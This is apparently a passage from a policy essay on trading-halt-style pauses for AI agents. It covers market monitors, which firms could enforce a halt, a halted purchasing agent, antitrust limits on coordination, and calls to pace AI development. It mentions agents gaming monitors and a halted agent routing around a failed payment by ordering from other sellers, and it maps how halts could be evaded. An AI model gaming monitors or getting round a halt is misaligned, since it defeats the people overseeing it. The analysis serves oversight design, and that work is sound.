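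Automatic monitors would look for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The market would first respond locally, for example by charging particular agents more for each transaction or limiting how often they can send requests. If that wasn't enough, it could pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

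This proposal relies heavily on the controlled market, which recreates the exchange. Agents have to pass through it, so its operator can stop them. But the agents are valuable because they affect the real world, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that every connection to that world is a possible leak. If firms could earn more by running agents outside the market, a halt inside it would send business to the firms that did so. The proposal is for a large future network of agents, so it doesn't explain how to persuade today's firms to join.

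They do recognise a related problem. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careful firms may lose to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful firms charge more. This could work for a hospital's supplier, whose customer has strong reasons to care about safety, but perhaps not for a shop competing on price.

They would also hide the details of the monitoring from agents to keep them from gaming it. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect that published thresholds can have on traders. But firms would find it harder to plan for halts and to check that the operator treated everyone alike.

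### What trading halts rely on

A trading halt needs venues that every order passes through, and AI agents have no equivalent. An agent that buys supplies may use a website, an email and a bank transfer, and no organisation handles all three.

A halt also depends on knowing who the participants are. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent digital identity tied to a verified legal owner. Otherwise, a firm could evade a halt by starting a new agent under another name. They also propose tracking delegated work, because stopping one agent doesn't stop a task it has already passed to another.

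Choosing a trigger for halting agents is harder. The S&P 500 is a single public number, and a 7% fall in it directly measures something the stock trading halt is meant to slow. A jump in transactions between agents could mean that they are out of control or that a big sale has started. Some serious faults, such as ordering the wrong medicine, may not change the number of transactions.

False alarms would be frequent unless the monitors were very accurate. A monitor that checked the market every minute and wrongly signaled a crisis once in 100,000 checks would cause about five unnecessary halts a year. If 1,000 smaller markets each had such a monitor, they would have about 14 unnecessary halts a day in total. US exchanges tolerate more false alarms than that in single shares because a five-minute pause in one share does little harm, but pausing every hospital's purchasing agent would do much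 more.

A joint halt also needs an authority that every competitor has to obey. The SEC can bind all the exchanges that trade US shares, but an American firm's agent might use a model hosted in Ireland to buy parts from Vietnam. The authority would also have to decide whether the halt covers people, as a trading halt does. If it covered only agents, a firm with human buyers could take business from firms without them. That would give firms a reason to keep some human buyers, but also a reason to lobby against halts.

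### Possible substitutes for the exchange

Four kinds of organisation or system could take on part of an exchange's role.

| Control point | What its operator can identify | What it can stop | How a firm could avoid the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, for comparison | The member firm and each order | All trading on the exchange | Trade elsewhere, unless other venues halt too |
| Model provider | The customer's account and its requests | Every agent that relies on the provider's models | Use another provider or run an open model |
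| Cloud host | The customer and the computing power it uses | Everything the customer runs there | Use another host or its own computers |
| Payment network | The payer, the seller and the amount | Payments, including those by people unless agents carry a label | Pay by another method or ask for credit |
| Agent protocol | Nothing by itself, but a registry could identify agents | Only software written to obey a pause message | Use software that ignores the message |

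Model providers are well placed to stop a fault in a model, because each can quickly cut off its own customers. But Breeden warns that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A firm that had prepared an open model as a backup could switch to it almost at once, and others could switch after some testing. A halt by providers might therefore work for an hour, but over six months many firms would probably get around it.

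A provider that stopped alone would face the same problem as a firm that withdrew alone, since many of its customers already use a second supplier. If all the large providers stopped together, most customers would have no immediate alternative, but the providers are competitors and would need legal permission to coordinate.

A cloud host can target AI agents less precisely because it may not know which of a customer's programs are agents. Cutting off the customer could also take down its website and payroll, and the people who would have to take over the agent's work might lose the records they need.

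For purchases, payment networks come closest to an exchange, since an agent can't easily complete a purchase without paying. Some networks already refuse suspicious payments, but to halt agents they would have to tell them from people. Breeden notes that AI firms and payment systems are each developing their own ways for agents to pay, and she worries about "walled gardens", separate systems that don't work together. If each system used its own label for agents, a common halt would have to work across all of them. Halting payments also wouldn't stop agents that set prices, negotiate or send emails.

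Protocols such as Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another, are shared message formats that work without anyone seeing every message. A protocol could define how one agent signals another to pause, which would make any halt more orderly, but someone else would have to make firms comply.

### Purchasing agents stopped halfway

Suppose a furniture maker's agent is buying materials for 500 chairs. By 2 p.m. it has paid $20,000 for timber, which is on its way. A seller is holding $8,000 of fabric for it until 5 p.m. The agent has also asked a freight company's agent to collect the fabric the next day, and that agent has passed the job to a third company's agent. Then an authority orders a halt because agents across the industry are placing duplicate orders.

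| Where the halt takes effect | The fabric | The lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | The reservation lapses unless a person pays by 5 p.m. | Comes anyway, because the booking already exists |
| Cloud hosts | The same, but staff may not be able to find the order | May not come, if the freight company's schedule is also offline |
| Payment networks | The payment fails, and the agent may try another seller | Comes anyway, if the freight company bills later |
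| Protocol with a pause message | The seller can extend the reservation | Waits, if each agent passes the message on |

In this example, the authority could increase the number of duplicate orders by halting payments, because the agent is still running and may treat the failed payment as an obstacle. If it orders the same fabric from two more sellers and all three payments go through once the halt ends, the firm will have spent $24,000 on fabric when it needed only $8,000 worth.

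An exchange avoids most of this because an order in its book either has traded or is waiting, and a firm can usually cancel a waiting order without owing anybody. A halt for purchasing agents should probably ban new commitments while letting people and agents finish the old ones. The timber would arrive, and the seller would pause the deadline on the fabric. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity and want safe procedures for resuming work, but somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as essential. Oxygen for a hospital clearly does, and fabric for chairs probably doesn't, although the workers waiting for it might disagree.

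Someone also has to pay if the halt itself causes a loss. If the reservation lapses and the price of fabric rises by $1,000, the furniture maker might blame the seller, the supplier of its agent or the authority. Breeden lists liability for wrong or fraudulent transactions by agents as an unsettled question, and liability for transactions that a halt interrupts is also unsettled.

The restart could recreate a race for speed. Suppose 40 agents are each waiting to buy 50 rolls of fabric and the seller has 1,200, enough for 24 of them. If all 40 restart at the same instant and the seller serves them in order of arrival, the fastest 24 get the fabric. The seller could instead hold an auction, as exchanges do when they reopen, and collect bids for ten minutes. An auction is easy to run for identical rolls of fabric but harder for a custom order with its own delivery date and terms.

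### Why rivals can't simply agree

Competitors that agree to switch off their agents may break competition law even if they mean well. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. An agreement to hold back a technology can break these rules even if it doesn't mention prices.

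A safety rationale doesn't automatically protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete for work on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and said the engineers should take that argument to Congress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

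A court would probably treat a narrow technical agreement, such as a common format for pause messages, more leniently than a promise by ten retailers not to let agents set prices before 2028. The retailers would be giving up agents that might have lowered prices for their customers.

Even a public announcement, which might be enough in Game B, can be risky, because an offer to stop if rivals do could look like an invitation to collude. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, for telling investors on a call how it would raise prices if its main rival cooperated. A firm that stops its agents without asking anything of its rivals doesn't run this risk.

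Firms can avoid the antitrust problem by having a government approve and supervise their agreement, as the SEC does when exchanges agree on price bands. Outside finance, the US Defense Production Act gives firms an antitrust defence when they carry out certain voluntary agreements the government sponsors for national defence. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI agents would qualify.

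Firms can also write a standard through an open technical body. This is safest when the standard covers how agents should stop and leaves each firm to decide when. The process has to be fair to rivals. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic tubing out of the code. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to their conduct. A standard for "safe" agents could shut out new suppliers in the same way if established suppliers wrote it.

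US law gives competitors much more freedom to seek legislation together than to agree on limits themselves. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), they can generally lobby for a law without violating antitrust rules, even if it would hurt rivals outside the group. Ten retailers that would run a serious antitrust risk by agreeing to slow their agents could therefore ask Congress to require the slowdown.

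### Taxes and liability

A tax, such as the one on automated tasks in "The AI Layoff Trap", needs no agreement among competitors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents to discourage floods of messages and very fast bargaining. They compare it to proposed taxes on financial transactions and acknowledge that it has drawbacks.

Canada's small fee on trading messages slowed many firms at once, but it made trading more expensive because it fell mostly on market makers. A tax on agents' messages could similarly burden a seller that updates its inventory every minute more than a buyer that sends one well-timed order.

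Liability can make it worthwhile for a firm to stop using an agent alone, without waiting for its rivals. Suppose an agent saves its owner $1 million a year but does $1.5 million of harm on average, of which only $0.3 million falls on the owner. The owner gains $0.7 million a year by keeping it. If the owner had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $0.5 million a year and would do better to switch the agent off. But if rivals' agents would take a further $0.6 million of business a year from a firm without one, the agent would be worth $1.6 million a year to its owner, who would keep it even under full liability.

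Courts may struggle to trace a loss through several agents with different owners. Tomašev and colleagues propose records that nobody can alter, and a deposit that an owner must pay before its agent takes on high-stakes work. The owner would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit would also cover part of the harm if the owner went bankrupt.

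### The call to slow AI developers

AI developers have recently begun asking for a joint slowdown instead of promising to stop alone. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" of AI development.

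Fudenberg and Koh recount that the leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort. The letter asked for the tools needed to pace development, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

Anthropic's two decisions make sense together if it expected to lose by pausing alone and to gain by slowing down with its rivals. That fits the claim about competitors, but a prisoner's dilemma would produce the same decisions. A company's public position is also weak evidence of how much it would lose by pausing. Anthropic could drop the commitment without anyone first measuring how many customers or months of progress it would have lost.

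Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. How far this is true depends on the rule. A safety review that costs $50 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. A limit on how far the most capable model may advance would instead hold back the leader while smaller companies caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, a company that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. The critics' case would be stronger if the large developers supported expensive reviews and opposed limits on their own lead.

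Even such a limit could help the leading firms if it reduced the pressure on them to improve their products or cut prices. Customers would then get worse products or higher prices, though they would also be safer if the slowdown worked.

Slowing development is also different from withdrawing agents that firms already use. It would delay the next model, but a retailer's rivals would keep the agents they have, so the retailer would have as much reason as before to keep its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that is already too advanced for current safety measures stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Conversely, if every retailer switched off its agents for a month, developers could go on training better ones.

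Pausing the development of models would also require different parties to cooperate than halting the use of agents. A handful of companies develop the most advanced models, while hundreds of thousands of firms may use them. A developer that pauses alone for six months could fall that far behind its competitors. A firm that switches off a purchasing agent can restart it the same afternoon, but it needs staff who can do the buying in the meantime.

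Slower development might still help a firm that is unsure whether to keep its agents. If rivals' agents improve by 5% a year instead of 20%, the disadvantage of going without agents grows more slowly, and the firm has longer to train people before it decides.
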